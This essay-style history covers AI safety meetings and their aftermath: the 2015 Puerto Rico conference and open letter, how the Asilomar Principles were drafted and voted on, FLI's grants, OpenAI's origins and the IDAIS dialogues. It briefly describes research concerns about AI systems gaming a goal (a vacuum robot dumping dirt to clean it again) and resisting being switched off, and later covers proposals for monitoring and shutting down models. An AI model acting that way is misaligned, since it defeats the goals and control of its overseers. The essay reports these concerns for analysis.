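The clearest account of this mechanism at an AI meeting is a blog post on Slate Star Codex by Scott Alexander, who attended the 2017 meeting. According to Alexander, one of the best-received talks was about "breaking the taboo" on AI safety research. The speaker mentioned a postdoc who had hidden his interest in the subject from his professor, and later learned that the professor was secretly researching it too.

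This is pluralistic ignorance between two people, since each man hid from the other an interest they shared. The story is weak evidence, because Alexander heard it from a speaker and, under the conference's confidentiality policy, named nobody, so outsiders can't check it or find out when it happened. The date matters because if the two men were still hiding their interest in 2016, the open letter that thousands of people signed in 2015 had not made the subject safe to discuss in their department.

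Alexander thought the conference was a very successful attempt to make the subject normal. He joked that the range of topics let guests tell their friends they had come to hear about unemployed Go players and just happened to be nearby when Musk spoke about superintelligence. Researchers who had publicly doubted superintelligence heard prestigious people call for an end to the taboo on the subject, and heard the audience applaud. Other guests then talked about the large grants they had won to work on it.

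He concluded that the conference had created common knowledge that everyone thought alignment research valuable, "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed". Nobody can know something that is false, so if the agreement did not exist, the guests shared a mistaken belief about each other. Applause can produce that mistake, because people also clap out of politeness or because they enjoyed a talk. A doubter in the audience might have concluded that he was the only one and kept quiet, in which case the meeting would have replaced one kind of pluralistic ignorance with another.

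Other guests also thought that participants largely agreed. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, Selman reported much more agreement about AI safety among the participants than there had been in Puerto Rico. In the Future of Life Institute's *Toby Walsh Interview* (2017), Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, said he saw a community forming and "some consensus". He was pleased that critics who used to tell AI researchers they would never succeed were now asking what would happen if they did. Both men were describing what they thought other people believed, and a meeting of this kind should change such impressions first. Neither was a neutral witness, since Selman was a co-organiser and Walsh was already campaigning against autonomous weapons.

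### The open letter of 2015

FLI released the first public statement of agreement, an open letter, on 11 January 2015, six days after the Puerto Rico meeting. With it came a longer document on research priorities, drafted by Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey of the Future of Humanity Institute. According to a notice from the Future of Humanity Institute (2015), the letter circulated at the conference. CRASSH's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from a Cambridge research centre, describes the research priorities as a result of the conference.

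The drafting had probably begun well before the guests arrived. The 23 January version of Russell, Dewey and Tegmark's *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015) cites a web page accessed on 27 November 2014. The authors thanked Janos Kramar and Richard Mallah for major input and named 17 other people who had given feedback. Most of the 17 had been in Puerto Rico, but Horvitz, for example, is not on the guest list. The meeting therefore gave a small group's draft many more readers, but outsiders cannot tell what those readers changed without the earlier draft.

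The letter is mild. Its full text, in Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), claims a "broad consensus" only that AI research is progressing steadily and that its effect on society is likely to grow. The signatories recommended more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial, adding that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They mentioned the eradication of disease and poverty as possible benefits. They referred to harms only as "potential pitfalls" and did not use the words "extinction", "catastrophe" or "superintelligence".

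FLI's announcement was a little bolder than the letter. The signatories had written that AI research was progressing "steadily", but Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, wrote of "rapid progress". Some journalists went further. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* cited headlines from CNET and the BBC as examples of panic, called the BBC's false, and judged the letter "not ominous at all". Signatories who read these headlines might reasonably have felt that their names were being used to support something they had not signed.

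#### What the research priorities covered

The longer document covers much more ground. The short-term half starts with jobs and inequality, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy. It then divides the technical work into four problems:

- Verification means proving that a system has the formal properties its designers specified.
- Validity means making sure that a system which meets its specification does not behave badly anyway.
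- Security means preventing unauthorised people from manipulating the system.
- Control means keeping the ability to correct a system after it starts running.

Validity shows how a worry about superintelligence can begin as an ordinary engineering problem. A proof about an AI system has the form "if the environment satisfies these assumptions, the behaviour will satisfy these requirements". It can fail people because the assumptions are false or because they wrote the wrong requirements. The authors borrowed an example from Russell and Norvig's textbook, in which designers give a robot vacuum cleaner the goal of cleaning up as much dirt as possible, when they should have asked for a clean floor. If the robot can also empty its container, it will dump the same dirt on the floor and clean it up again, over and over.

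The long-term half applies the same four headings to systems that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks. The paper notes that a system pursuing almost any task has a reason to acquire resources and to avoid being switched off, since it can't finish the task if it is off. It calls for research on "corrigible" systems, which would let people shut them down or change their goals.

They also gave an argument for doing this work early that did not depend on thinking the danger was likely. Estimates of whether AI would reach such a level varied widely, they wrote, but few researchers would say with great confidence that the chance was negligible. They recalled that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine". A modest chance justifies a modest amount of research, just as a modest chance of fire justifies home insurance. Someone who put the risk at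 1 per cent and someone who put it at 50 per cent could both accept this, though they might disagree about how much research counts as modest.

The document doesn't mention extinction either. It comes closest when it quotes Horvitz's 2014 programme for Stanford on superintelligences that might "threaten humanity". Alongside that, it quotes the 2009 AAAI panel on its members' scepticism about an intelligence explosion. A reader who shared that scepticism could find it stated in the document and sign the letter in good conscience.

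The published version of *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) added a protest against people who had called its agenda "anti-AI". It first appeared in *AI Magazine*, which belongs to AAAI, and cites at least six technical reports from MIRI. Work from an organisation on the fringe of the field was therefore cited in the magazine of the field's own society. These citations did more for the standing of safety research than one would expect from the letter's careful wording.

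#### Who signed

More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed the open letter by the day of its release, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time *AI Magazine* printed it that winter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), and FLI's page now shows 11,251. Most signers can't have been AI researchers, since the magazine's editor listed filmmakers, students and health-care workers among them. FLI checked every published signature by email and with spam filters, and confirmed some through direct contact or a public declaration, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Open Letter Signatories* (2016). These checks help establish that a signer exists, but they don't measure expertise.

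The names near the top of the letter include LeCun, Hinton, Bengio and Etzioni, none of whom had been in Puerto Rico, as well as Bostrom and Yudkowsky. People who disagreed strongly about superintelligence, such as LeCun and Bostrom, could sign the same letter because they did not have to mention the subject.

*AI Magazine* described its list as the earliest signatories in the order in which they signed, but the order makes that hard to believe. The first three names are Russell, the president of AAAI and Horvitz. The three founders of DeepMind appear together, and Tegmark, the contact for questions about the letter, is near the end. FLI's page has almost the same order under the heading "Prominent Signatories". Whoever arranged the names, a hesitant professor who opened the page saw right away that the president of AAAI had signed. In Granovetter's terms, the names at the top had very likely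 met that professor's threshold before she reached the physicists and futurists.

### How FLI drafted the Asilomar Principles

For the 2017 meeting, FLI wanted a statement with more content. The purpose, according to the Future of Life Institute, was to discern the AI community's shared vision for AI, "should it exist". Its staff describe a process with six steps:

1. They reviewed existing reports on the opportunities and threats from AI and made a long list of views about how to manage the technology.
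2. They reduced the list to a set of principles by looking for overlaps and simplifying.
3. They surveyed the guests before the conference, asked for improvements and additions, and revised the list heavily.
4. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the principles. They proposed new ones, reworded others, and in several cases produced competing versions of the same principle.
5. FLI surveyed all the guests on how far they supported each version of each principle.
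6. It kept the 23 principles that had at least 90 per cent support.

Alexander saw the fourth step from one of the tables. He thought most of the principles were "generic platitudes" and found it hilarious to watch brilliant people debate them. A Harvard philosophy professor moderated his table, explained the moral idea behind each suggestion, and led the group to what seemed in hindsight the obviously correct answer. Friends at other tables told him that some guests rolled their eyes and others became very emotional, and his girlfriend said people at some tables nearly came to blows. Guests answered the final survey after discussions that “differed in quality, and perhaps in direction, from table to table, so the survey did not collect 160 independent opinions.

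Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), the text that came out of the meeting, has five principles on research, thirteen on ethics and values, and five on longer-term issues. Many, such as the principle that AI systems should be safe and secure, would suit any code of professional conduct. Among the longer-term principles, however, principle 21 refers to "catastrophic or existential risks", under principle 22, systems that improve or copy themselves should be strictly controlled, and principle 23 is about superintelligence. Researchers who in 2015 had signed a text about "potential pitfalls" were now willing to sign one that included the word "existential", although none of the principles contains an estimate of how likely such risks are.

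#### Ninety per cent of whom

FLI wrote that each principle had the support of at least 90 per cent of "the conference participants". A 2017 Gizmodo report put it at "at least 90 per cent of the attendees". Both phrases suggest a percentage of everyone who came. FLI sent its last survey to all the guests, but in its account it does not say how many answered, and few surveys get a reply from everyone.

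The 90 per cent figure probably refers to those who answered the survey, so the missing number of respondents could make a large difference. FLI named 158 guests, and 90 per cent support among them would take 143 people. If only 100 filled in the survey, a principle needed just 90 supporters, or 57 per cent of the guests.

The guests also included lawyers, economists, funders and FLI's own staff. Even if all 158 replied, a principle could still pass with 15 people rejecting it. Those 15 could all have been AI researchers, and the published figure would be the same.

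The 90 per cent rule also does not show how many guests accepted the whole list, because FLI applied it to each principle separately. Suppose that 160 guests answered and 16 of them rejected each principle. If a different 16 rejected each of the first ten, every guest would have rejected at least one principle, and all 23 principles would still have passed. The real objections surely overlapped more than that, but the rule still does not show that most guests agreed with everything they were later invited to sign.

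#### Why vague wording tends to win

When organisers offer several versions of a principle and keep the one with the most support, they favour the wording that the fewest people object to. In the invented vote below, 100 guests consider three versions of a principle about catastrophic risk and may support as many as they like. The table shows how many guests in each group support each version.

| Guests | Number | "Labs must halt any project that could cause extinction" | "Labs must spend a tenth of their budget on preventing catastrophe" | "Labs must manage risks in proportion to their size" |
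|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 40 | 38 | 39 | 37 |
| Undecided | 35 | 12 | 28 | 34 |
| Doubtful | 25 | 0 | 3 | 24 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 70 | 95 |

Only the third version reaches 90 per cent. It would win even if all 70 supporters of the budget rule preferred that rule, because the survey asks what people can support rather than what they like best. Its supporters agree on the wording but not on any action. Worried guests think the risk is enormous, so they read "in proportion to their size" as a demand for enormous effort, while doubtful guests think it is tiny and read the same words as permission to do almost nothing.

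Principle 21 is worded in a similar way, calling for planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact". Patrick Lin, a philosopher who was at Asilomar, told Conn that he agreed with the principle in general but worried about the word "commensurate". He imagined a catastrophe that would affect everyone in the world but had a one in 100 million chance of happening. If it killed all of the roughly 7.5 billion people alive in 2017, the expected number of deaths would be 75, fewer than die on American roads on a typical day. Counting a possible 10 million billion future people as well would raise the expected deaths to about 100 million. Lin's point was that how much planning and mitigation is commensurate depends on whether people look at the probability, the damage or the two multiplied together, and the principle doesn't specify which.

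FLI's account doesn't include the rejected versions, so outsiders can't check whether vaguer wordings were chosen over sharper ones at Asilomar. Some of the vagueness was there from the start, because FLI built its first list from points that earlier reports shared. Alexander had already seen the platitudes that amused him before the final survey took place.

### What Dan Weld's signature meant

Weld's doubts went beyond principle 19, "Capability Caution". He was more critical in the full conversation, the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview*, than in the extract that FLI printed with the principles. He had been "a little bit torn" about signing. He disliked the wording of many principles and was unhappy that the list ranked them equally, since he thought some mattered far more than others. He also said that many would be just as true of biotechnology or pesticides, so applying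 them only to AI implied that AI was the greater worry. He signed because he thought the spirit was right and that it was important to move forward.

The list of signatories counts both Weld and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, as supporters of principle 19, Capability Caution, which concerns the limits of future AI. They supported it for nearly opposite reasons. Weld accepted the principle but called the concern he saw behind it a distraction. Yampolskiy compared it to cryptography, where researchers plan for the worst case, and concluded that people should assume AI will become as capable as possible and prepare for that.

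Weld asked how he could possibly disagree with principle 21, on catastrophic and existential risks, since nobody favours ignoring the risks of a technology. He then explained that he did not think people should spend much time worrying about existential risk from AI. The third column of votes in the invented table arises in this way, when doubters sign a conditional sentence because they find it true.

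Weld thought the immediate danger from AI depends less on a system's intelligence than on how much power people give it to act and how well they constrain it. He noted that the trading software of Knight Capital, an American financial firm, had lost $440 million in 45 minutes, while AlphaGo, DeepMind's far more intelligent Go program, had hurt nobody. He wanted more research on systems that can explain their decisions, and he was glad that some people were working on the problems of human-level AI. He and Etzioni had argued for safe autonomous software in a 1994 paper, which the 2015 research priorities quoted. Weld also signed the 2015 letter (University of Washington, *UW’s Calo, Weld advocate research for ‘robust, beneficial’ artificial intelligence*, 2015).

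Weld said in the interview that he had wanted to argue at Asilomar that machines would surpass people at many narrow tasks long before they did so in general, and that these systems would bring their own dangers, but he "never really found the right time." If a senior professor with a long record in the field left without making his main objection, quieter guests probably did too, and others would have taken their silence for agreement.

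The Future of Life Institute deserves credit for publishing all this on its own website. Its *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles* links to interviews with 15 people and invites readers to disagree politely. But most people who cite the principles cite the number of signatures, and few will have read the interviews.

### Critics and defenders of the wording

The most detailed published criticism of the text comes from Blue and Hogan, who found many of the principles vague or inconsistent. The first principle contrasts "undirected" intelligence with "beneficial" intelligence, but intelligence can be both undirected and beneficial, or directed and harmful. Under the third, there should be a "healthy exchange" between researchers and policy-makers, though open conflict between an industry and its regulators may be healthier than harmony. The principle on personal privacy covers the data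 that people generate but not the data that companies collect about them. These are fair criticisms of the drafting, and a few words would have fixed the last problem.

Blue and Hogan also argue that FLI used the principles to set an agenda for longtermism, the view that protecting the distant future should be a priority, and so drew attention away from harms that AI systems were already causing. Five of the 23 principles concern the long term, and others deal with privacy, courts, shared wealth and autonomous weapons, so the charge doesn't describe the whole list well. It is more plausible if those five were the ones FLI most needed respected scientists to sign. They weaken their case slightly by writing that more than 1,000 people took part in the meeting, when FLI named 158. Their case is stronger when they quote Paul Berg, who organised the biologists' Asilomar meeting. Berg warned in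 2008 that scientists from publicly funded institutions have to settle such questions with the public early, because it is too late once corporate scientists dominate the field. By 2017 companies employed many of the leading AI researchers.

Journalists immediately noticed that the principles were bland. GeekWire wrote that they kept close to "common-sense cautions". Gizmodo pointed out that nobody had provided a way to enforce or update them, so developers could ignore them without consequences. It still thought people were better off having them.

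Anthony Aguirre of FLI defended the vagueness. He told Gizmodo he hoped people would interpret the goal of "beneficial intelligence" in many ways, because what mattered most was getting developers to think about their tools' consequences as well as their power. Lin supported the principles because FLI had combined recent lists from several bodies, including Stanford, the engineers' association IEEE and the White House, in something like a "meta-analysis". He thought norms could influence behaviour without laws behind them, but warned that people would be "in for a rough ride" if norms were their main defence.

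The threshold model gives another reason for broad wording. If a researcher will speak only after 60 colleagues have done so, a precise statement with 50 signatures won't lead her to speak, but a loose one with 1,000 could. By the time Gizmodo reported on the principles, nearly 2,300 people had endorsed them, including 880 AI and robotics researchers. FLI's page later gave the number of such researchers as 1,200. But signatures on a loose statement reveal little about the signers' views. If the researcher realises that Weld and Yampolskiy could both sign, she learns that her colleagues will tolerate the subject, which may be enough to make her speak, but she still doesn't know how many of them are worried.

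Broad wording also helps in politics. California unanimously adopted a measure supporting the principles on 30 August 2018, according to the Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018). The first version in the invented table would probably not have won a unanimous vote. The endorsement put the phrase "existential risks" on the state's official record but placed no obligations on companies. A 2023 California resolution, available on LegiScan, quotes the principles in full.

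In March 2023 FLI put the principles to a more demanding use, in an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. As Blue and Hogan recount, FLI cited the "widely-endorsed" Asilomar Principles and quoted principle 20, under which advanced AI should be planned for and managed "with commensurate care and resources". FLI argued that this was not happening. The people who signed the principles in 2017 had agreed to commensurate care, but they had not been asked whether it could include a pause.

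## Grants and organisations that followed the 2015 meeting

FLI's grants after the Puerto Rico meeting are better evidence of whether anyone's work changed than the signatures on the open letter, because a research project takes years and a researcher can sign a letter in a minute.

### From Musk's pledge to 37 projects

Musk spoke at the meeting in early January 2015, and by the middle of the month FLI had announced that he would give it $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, attributes the gift to the agreement Musk saw in the open letter. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", Musk said at the time, and he agreed with them. But Musk was already worried before he went to Puerto Rico; the group from Facebook had tried to talk him out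 of his fears two months earlier.

The Future of Life Institute's call for proposals, issued the same month, was much blunter than the letter. FLI wrote that creating human-level AI would be the biggest event in human history and that "it might also be the last, unless we learn how to avoid the risks". It gave priority to research that would still matter if AI far surpassed its current abilities, but it also accepted work on near-term problems whose solutions were likely to be first steps toward solving long-term ones.

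Nearly 300 researchers and groups applied. They asked for $105 million in total, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016), and FLI could pay about a fifteenth of that. Musk had capped the first round at $6 million and wanted it spread evenly over three years. Many applicants needed money for only one or two years, so FLI could not have spent the whole sum under those terms. Open Philanthropy, which had followed the process closely, solved this by adding $1,186,000. About eight of the projects that eventually won grants had been below the cut-off when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute.

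FLI announced 37 grant winners on 1 July 2015. Its annual report gives the total as $7.1 million, while its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives $6.5 million. The individual amounts in the annual report add up to $6.7 million, which the table below divides by type of recipient.

| Recipients | Grants | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in AI and neighbouring sciences | 23 | $3,679,000 |
| People and organisations already devoted to AI risk | 10 | $2,516,000 |
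| Law, ethics, policy and economics | 4 | $510,000 |
| Total | 37 | $6,705,000 |

The second row includes MIRI, staff of the Future of Humanity Institute, a few individuals such as Paul Christiano, and two training programmes connected with the Center for Applied Rationality in Berkeley. The programme's largest grant by far, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a joint Oxford-Cambridge centre on AI policy and made up more than half of the row's total. MIRI's *An Astounding Year* gives MIRI's share as $300,000.

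AI academics received 55 per cent of the money, but that share overstates how much went to newcomers to the discussion of AI risk. Russell, Rossi and Selman, who together received about $643,000, had helped to organise the Puerto Rico meeting. Their grants aren't evidence of favouritism, since FLI had promised confidential review by outside experts and Open Philanthropy thought the panel chose on quality.

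The grants were small. FLI told finalists they had a better chance if they asked for less than $100,000, and many projects ended up with around $60,000 a year, less than the cost of one graduate student. Some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew, and Open Philanthropy suspected that the low budgets were part of the reason. It also noticed that cutting-edge topics such as deep learning were under-represented among the winners.

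### Four grant winners

FLI held a workshop for its grant holders in California in January 2017. According to Conn's programme, 25 people gave talks about their grants. The four below, hand-picked from those speakers, were university computer scientists who were not known for work on catastrophic AI risk before 2015. Grant holders who travelled to speak at the workshop were probably more interested in the subject than those who did not attend.

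Percy Liang of Stanford received $255,160 to build machine learning systems that can detect when they are unable to make reliable predictions. Ordinary systems make predictions even when an input is unlike anything in their training data. By 2016 Liang's group had published a method in which a program answers only if every model that fits its training data gives the same answer. Liang and Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford doctoral student, had also published a way to estimate a system's error rate on new, unlabelled data. Both papers closely match what Liang had promised.

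Stefano Ermon, also at Stanford, received $250,000 to develop methods of reasoning about probabilities with guarantees of accuracy. The argument for the project was that existing methods could not rule out a catastrophic failure in, say, a self-driving car. The Future of Life Institute lists four papers from Ermon's group, on faster or more accurate ways of counting, sampling and approximating. Their titles don't mention safety, and researchers would have wanted such guarantees for many other reasons. Ermon did join the Asilomar panel on technical research that could improve the chances of a good outcome from superintelligence.

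Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon received $200,000 to work on robots that explain their decisions to people. When FLI announced the grant, she said she was glad to work on making robots more transparent. That is a reasonable goal for a robot that moves around an office building, whatever one thinks of superintelligence. Her group published two papers in 2016 on getting a mobile robot to describe in words what it had done.

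Moshe Vardi of Rice University received $69,000 for a one-day summit in Washington on AI and the future of work. The proposal described media treatment of the subject as "typically-alarmist". FLI lists no research paper from the grant.

FLI's list of publications stops in 2016, when most of the projects had one or two years left to run. Since then Ermon has helped develop direct preference optimisation, a common method for training language models on people's preferences, and Liang has led a large effort to test language models. Veloso left to run AI research at the bank JPMorgan Chase. Ermon and Liang may have kept an interest that the grants encouraged, but thousands of researchers without FLI grants also moved into these subjects as language models improved.

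Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) repeats FLI's figure of 43 peer-reviewed papers. FLI's list has 43 entries, but several are working papers or technical reports, and one is from 2013, two years before the programme existed. At least ten come from people at MIRI or the Future of Humanity Institute. The entries that deal most directly with controlling advanced AI mostly come from people who were already worried about AI risk. One example is a paper from Russell's group in which a robot has to work out what a person wants while helping them get it.

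### Changed work and changed belief

Dan Weld also received a grant from FLI, $200,000 for research on planning systems that would not knowingly break social norms. He signed the Asilomar Principles although he thought existential risk deserved little worry. He had been interested in safe software since 1994, so the grant may not have changed the direction of his work much either.

Weld's case is probably not rare, because worried and unworried researchers could apply with the same proposal. Suppose 20 out of 100 professors are worried about an AI catastrophe, and half of them apply for a grant, while a quarter of the other 80 apply. The worried professors are twice as likely to apply, but they make up only 10 of the 30 applicants. If the reviewers choose on scientific merit alone, about two thirds of the grants will go to people who are not worried.

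A grant is stronger evidence about work, because the recipient has to report each year on what the money paid for. But a researcher can still describe an existing project in new language, and Open Philanthropy became more concerned about this after watching the programme for a year and a half. It thought nine of the 37 projects were promising and would probably not have happened without the grants, and it singled out four others as especially likely to help the field grow. People and organisations already in Open Philanthropy's own circle of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, would probably have pursued similar projects anyway.

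Open Philanthropy had low confidence in these figures and had not studied the projects in depth. It also had reason to judge the programme favourably, because it had paid for it and had since hired Daniel Dewey, who had helped FLI to run it. Even so, it named only nine projects that it thought were both promising and unlikely to have happened without the grants. If that rough guess is right, the programme changed what some of its winners worked on, but probably not most of them.

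### Workshops, government agencies and a new centre

In its annual report, FLI credits the conference, the letters and the grants with getting other groups to take up the cause. Its first example is a workshop on AI and ethics at AAAI's 2015 conference, which MIRI also lists among the signs of new interest. But AAAI met in late January that year, about three weeks after the Puerto Rico meeting ended, and organisers of academic workshops normally ask for papers months in advance. The meeting can hardly have caused the workshop, which is better evidence that some AI researchers were already interested.

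Later workshops are more firmly connected to the 2015 meeting. In June 2016 Steinhardt, Liang, Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University and others ran "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild" at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main gatherings. Two of the organisers worked at MIRI. Participants discussed how to protect systems from deliberate attack and how to train them when the designers' assumptions may be wrong. FLI's grants helped pay for the workshop, so there is a documented path to it from the meeting, through the letter and Musk's money. FLI also lists a workshop on ethics at the 2016 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence among those it funded. The link to a symposium at the Neural Information Processing Systems conference in December 2015 is that Richard Mallah, an FLI volunteer, helped organise it.

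The grants also paid for more meetings like the one in Puerto Rico. The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute in New York State, received $180,000 for a series of workshops on controlling autonomous machines. Russell and Selman were among the chairs. The first workshop, in April 2016, had 25 participants. For the second, the organisers planned to invite leading scientists who were new to the problem, hoping they would take it up as "a serious research agenda".

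The evidence on government funding is mixed. Open Philanthropy understood that a programme director at the US National Science Foundation contacted Russell partly because of the open letter. Russell then pressed for wording similar to FLI's in one of the foundation's calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy also thought that an explainable AI programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, might be related to the publicity around the grants, but it had no specific information connecting them, and only the timing supports a link.

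The most important academic organisation to come out of this period is Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which opened at Berkeley in 2016 and later helped to organise the first IDAIS meeting. FLI was one of its funders, according to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, but Open Philanthropy gave far more, $5.5 million. Russell had been arguing since before 2015 that AI risk deserved concern. The meeting helped to make funders willing to back him, though he might well have found the money without it.

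### OpenAI and the objection to drawing attention

OpenAI began in December 2015, eleven months after the meeting, as a non-profit laboratory with Musk and Sam Altman among its founders. According to Quotewise, Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI said that people once held a conference about the risk of AI disaster and "what came out of that conference was OpenAI". He doesn't name the conference in the quotation, but the date he gives, 2015, fits the Puerto Rico meeting.

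Some of the people involved in OpenAI had attended the Puerto Rico meeting. Musk was there, as was Ilya Sutskever, then at Google, who became OpenAI's research director. Altman was not. But when Musk testified in April 2026 in his lawsuit against OpenAI, he traced its founding to an argument with Larry Page of Google, who called him a "specieist", as Fortune (2026) reported. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Page was objecting that Musk put the survival of humanity above that of AI. The newspaper also cites evidence that Musk and Altman agreed in 2015 to build AI more responsibly than Google and Facebook, which they saw as driven by profit.

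Musk was not a neutral witness, since he accused OpenAI of betraying its charitable purpose and so had a reason to stress its founders' noble motives. The judge dismissed his claims after an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported. But his account fits Altman's 2015 emails to him, in which Altman doubted that anyone could stop AI development and suggested that someone other than Google should develop it first. The meeting may have introduced Musk to useful people and ideas, but nobody has produced a document showing that OpenAI would not have existed without it.

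Yudkowsky's objection, which doesn't depend on one conference, is that the founders misunderstood the problem. They feared that a secretive elite would control powerful AI, so they set out to develop it openly. He thought the real danger was that nobody knew how to build it safely. While that is the case, another well-funded laboratory makes things worse because it speeds everyone up. Warning rich and ambitious people that AI could be the most powerful technology in history is also likely to make some of them want it.

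The usual reply is that the race would have happened anyway. Google already owned DeepMind, and Musk testified that Google then had all the money, computers and talent. Companies could see that AI would be profitable without being warned about extinction. On this view, it is better for some of the leading laboratories to belong to people who take the danger seriously, since they can study the most capable systems and may be more willing to slow down.

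This reply is reasonable for DeepMind, which already existed, but weaker for OpenAI, because Altman had used the same argument to justify starting a new laboratory. If everyone who fears a race enters it for that reason, their fear helps to cause the race. Something similar happened with Dario Amodei, who sat on the review panel for FLI's grants, joined OpenAI, and then left to co-found Anthropic, now one of its main rivals. Open Philanthropy thought, without much confidence, that taking part in the grant process might have helped Amodei engage with AI safety. The wider effort to draw attention to AI risk is probably partly responsible for these laboratories, since their founders cited that risk as a reason for starting them. The case against the Puerto Rico meeting itself rests mostly on who attended and what happened afterwards.

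## How the dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists work

Guests at FLI's meetings in 2015 and 2017 could learn what colleagues in North America and Europe thought about AI risk, but hardly anything about opinion in China. By 2023 Chinese companies were building large AI models, so safety rules that only Western laboratories followed would have left out a large part of the field. IDAIS began in October of that year to bring senior Chinese and Western scientists together in person.

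### Founders, organisers and money

Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first dialogue. Bengio had been a guest at Asilomar in 2017, and Russell had helped to organise the Puerto Rico meeting. Yao and Zhang work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Zhang used to be president of Baidu and founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. Yao, like Bengio, has won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. His course at Tsinghua trained the founders of many of China's top technology companies, according to a New York Times report reprinted in Portside's *Sunday Science*. An invitation from him presumably carries as much weight in Beijing as one from Russell and Norvig did with American professors.

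People from the AI safety field handled the organising. FAR.AI, an American non-profit that researches AI safety, organised and ran the first meeting, according to its *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who had worked on that meeting, later founded the Safe AI Forum. *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks* says the forum started as a project inside FAR.AI and became independent in the second half of 2024. FLI had divided the work similarly, with specialists in AI risk making the arrangements and better-known scientists lending their names.

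The Safe AI Forum takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, according to FAR.AI's page *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, but the page does not name the forum's funders. Local partners also help. The Venice meeting took place in a building owned by Nicolas Berggruen, a guest at Asilomar in 2017, and the president of his think tank, Dawn Nakagawa, took part and signed the statement. Refusing company money removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but Pugwash's trouble over Cyrus Eaton's money is a good reason to name the funders.

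The IDAIS organisers gave three aims in 2023: to build a shared understanding of the risks from advanced AI, to inform talks between governments, and to prepare for further cooperation. FLI's stated aim in 2015 had been to find research topics, whereas IDAIS aimed from the start to inform governments. CHAI released the first IDAIS statement on 31 October 2023, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit.

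This makes IDAIS a track 2 dialogue, like Pugwash. Guest and colleagues had in mind talks among mostly technical people, with no official government representatives. IDAIS roughly fits, though several signatories had ties to a government or worked for a public body. Karine Perset, who signed in 2023, worked for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. Ong Chen Hui, who signed in Venice, was a senior executive of the Singaporean agency that regulates media and promotes digital technology. Wei Kai and Hu Naying, who signed in Shanghai, worked for a think tank affiliated with the Chinese state. Fu Ying, who has signed since Beijing, is a former Chinese diplomat. None of them appears to have negotiated for a government, but some could easily pass a message to one.

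### From technical sessions to a meeting with officials

The meeting in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024 is a clear example of how a dialogue runs. FAR.AI described it in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). On the first day, scientists presented their research on AI safety, discussed possible systems of regulation, and produced a joint statement. On the second day, they presented the statement to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the AI company 01.AI.

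The organisers said the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but did not name them. This is weak evidence of what the officials thought, because officials who have agreed to meet a group of famous scientists are likely to be polite.

In Venice, too, the group spent the first half of the meeting on the statement and then presented it to policy experts, including former heads of state, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). In Shanghai, the scientists again finished their technical discussions before meeting officials and technology executives. Tsinghua University mentions three days of drafting and discussion in London but no session with officials.

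Under this order, officials see the text only when it is finished, so they cannot water it down and have no stake in it. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, is an unusual case. By IDAIS's account, she joined the Venice meeting with the policymakers on its second day, and she also signed the statement.

The participants had only one day in Beijing to agree on a set of red lines and a plan for enforcing them, so somebody probably arrived with a draft, as FLI's authors apparently did in 2015. The organisers' accounts mention no vote and no objections. FLI published its 90 per cent rule, but an outsider cannot tell whether everyone supported a given sentence in an IDAIS statement or some merely tolerated it.

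### From general concern to red lines

The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, puts it at Bletchley Park, but both CHAI and IDAIS give Ditchley. Gardels probably confused it with the British government's summit, which took place at Bletchley Park and opened the day after the statement came out. IDAIS gives the date as 31 October 2023, but that is the date of the press release in which CHAI placed the meeting "earlier this month".

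The 19 signatories, who included Tegmark, wrote that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades", a stronger claim than FLI's 2015 letter or the Asilomar Principles had made. The Ditchley group was also much smaller, and only four of its members worked in China: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Zhang HongJiang, who chaired the Beijing Academy of AI.

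The signatories asked governments to make developers register any model above a certain capability level, including copies of open-source models, and to monitor large data centres. Developers would have to accept independent audits. If a system crossed a red line, its operators would have to shut down every copy immediately, but the statement did not define the red lines. The signatories also wanted leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

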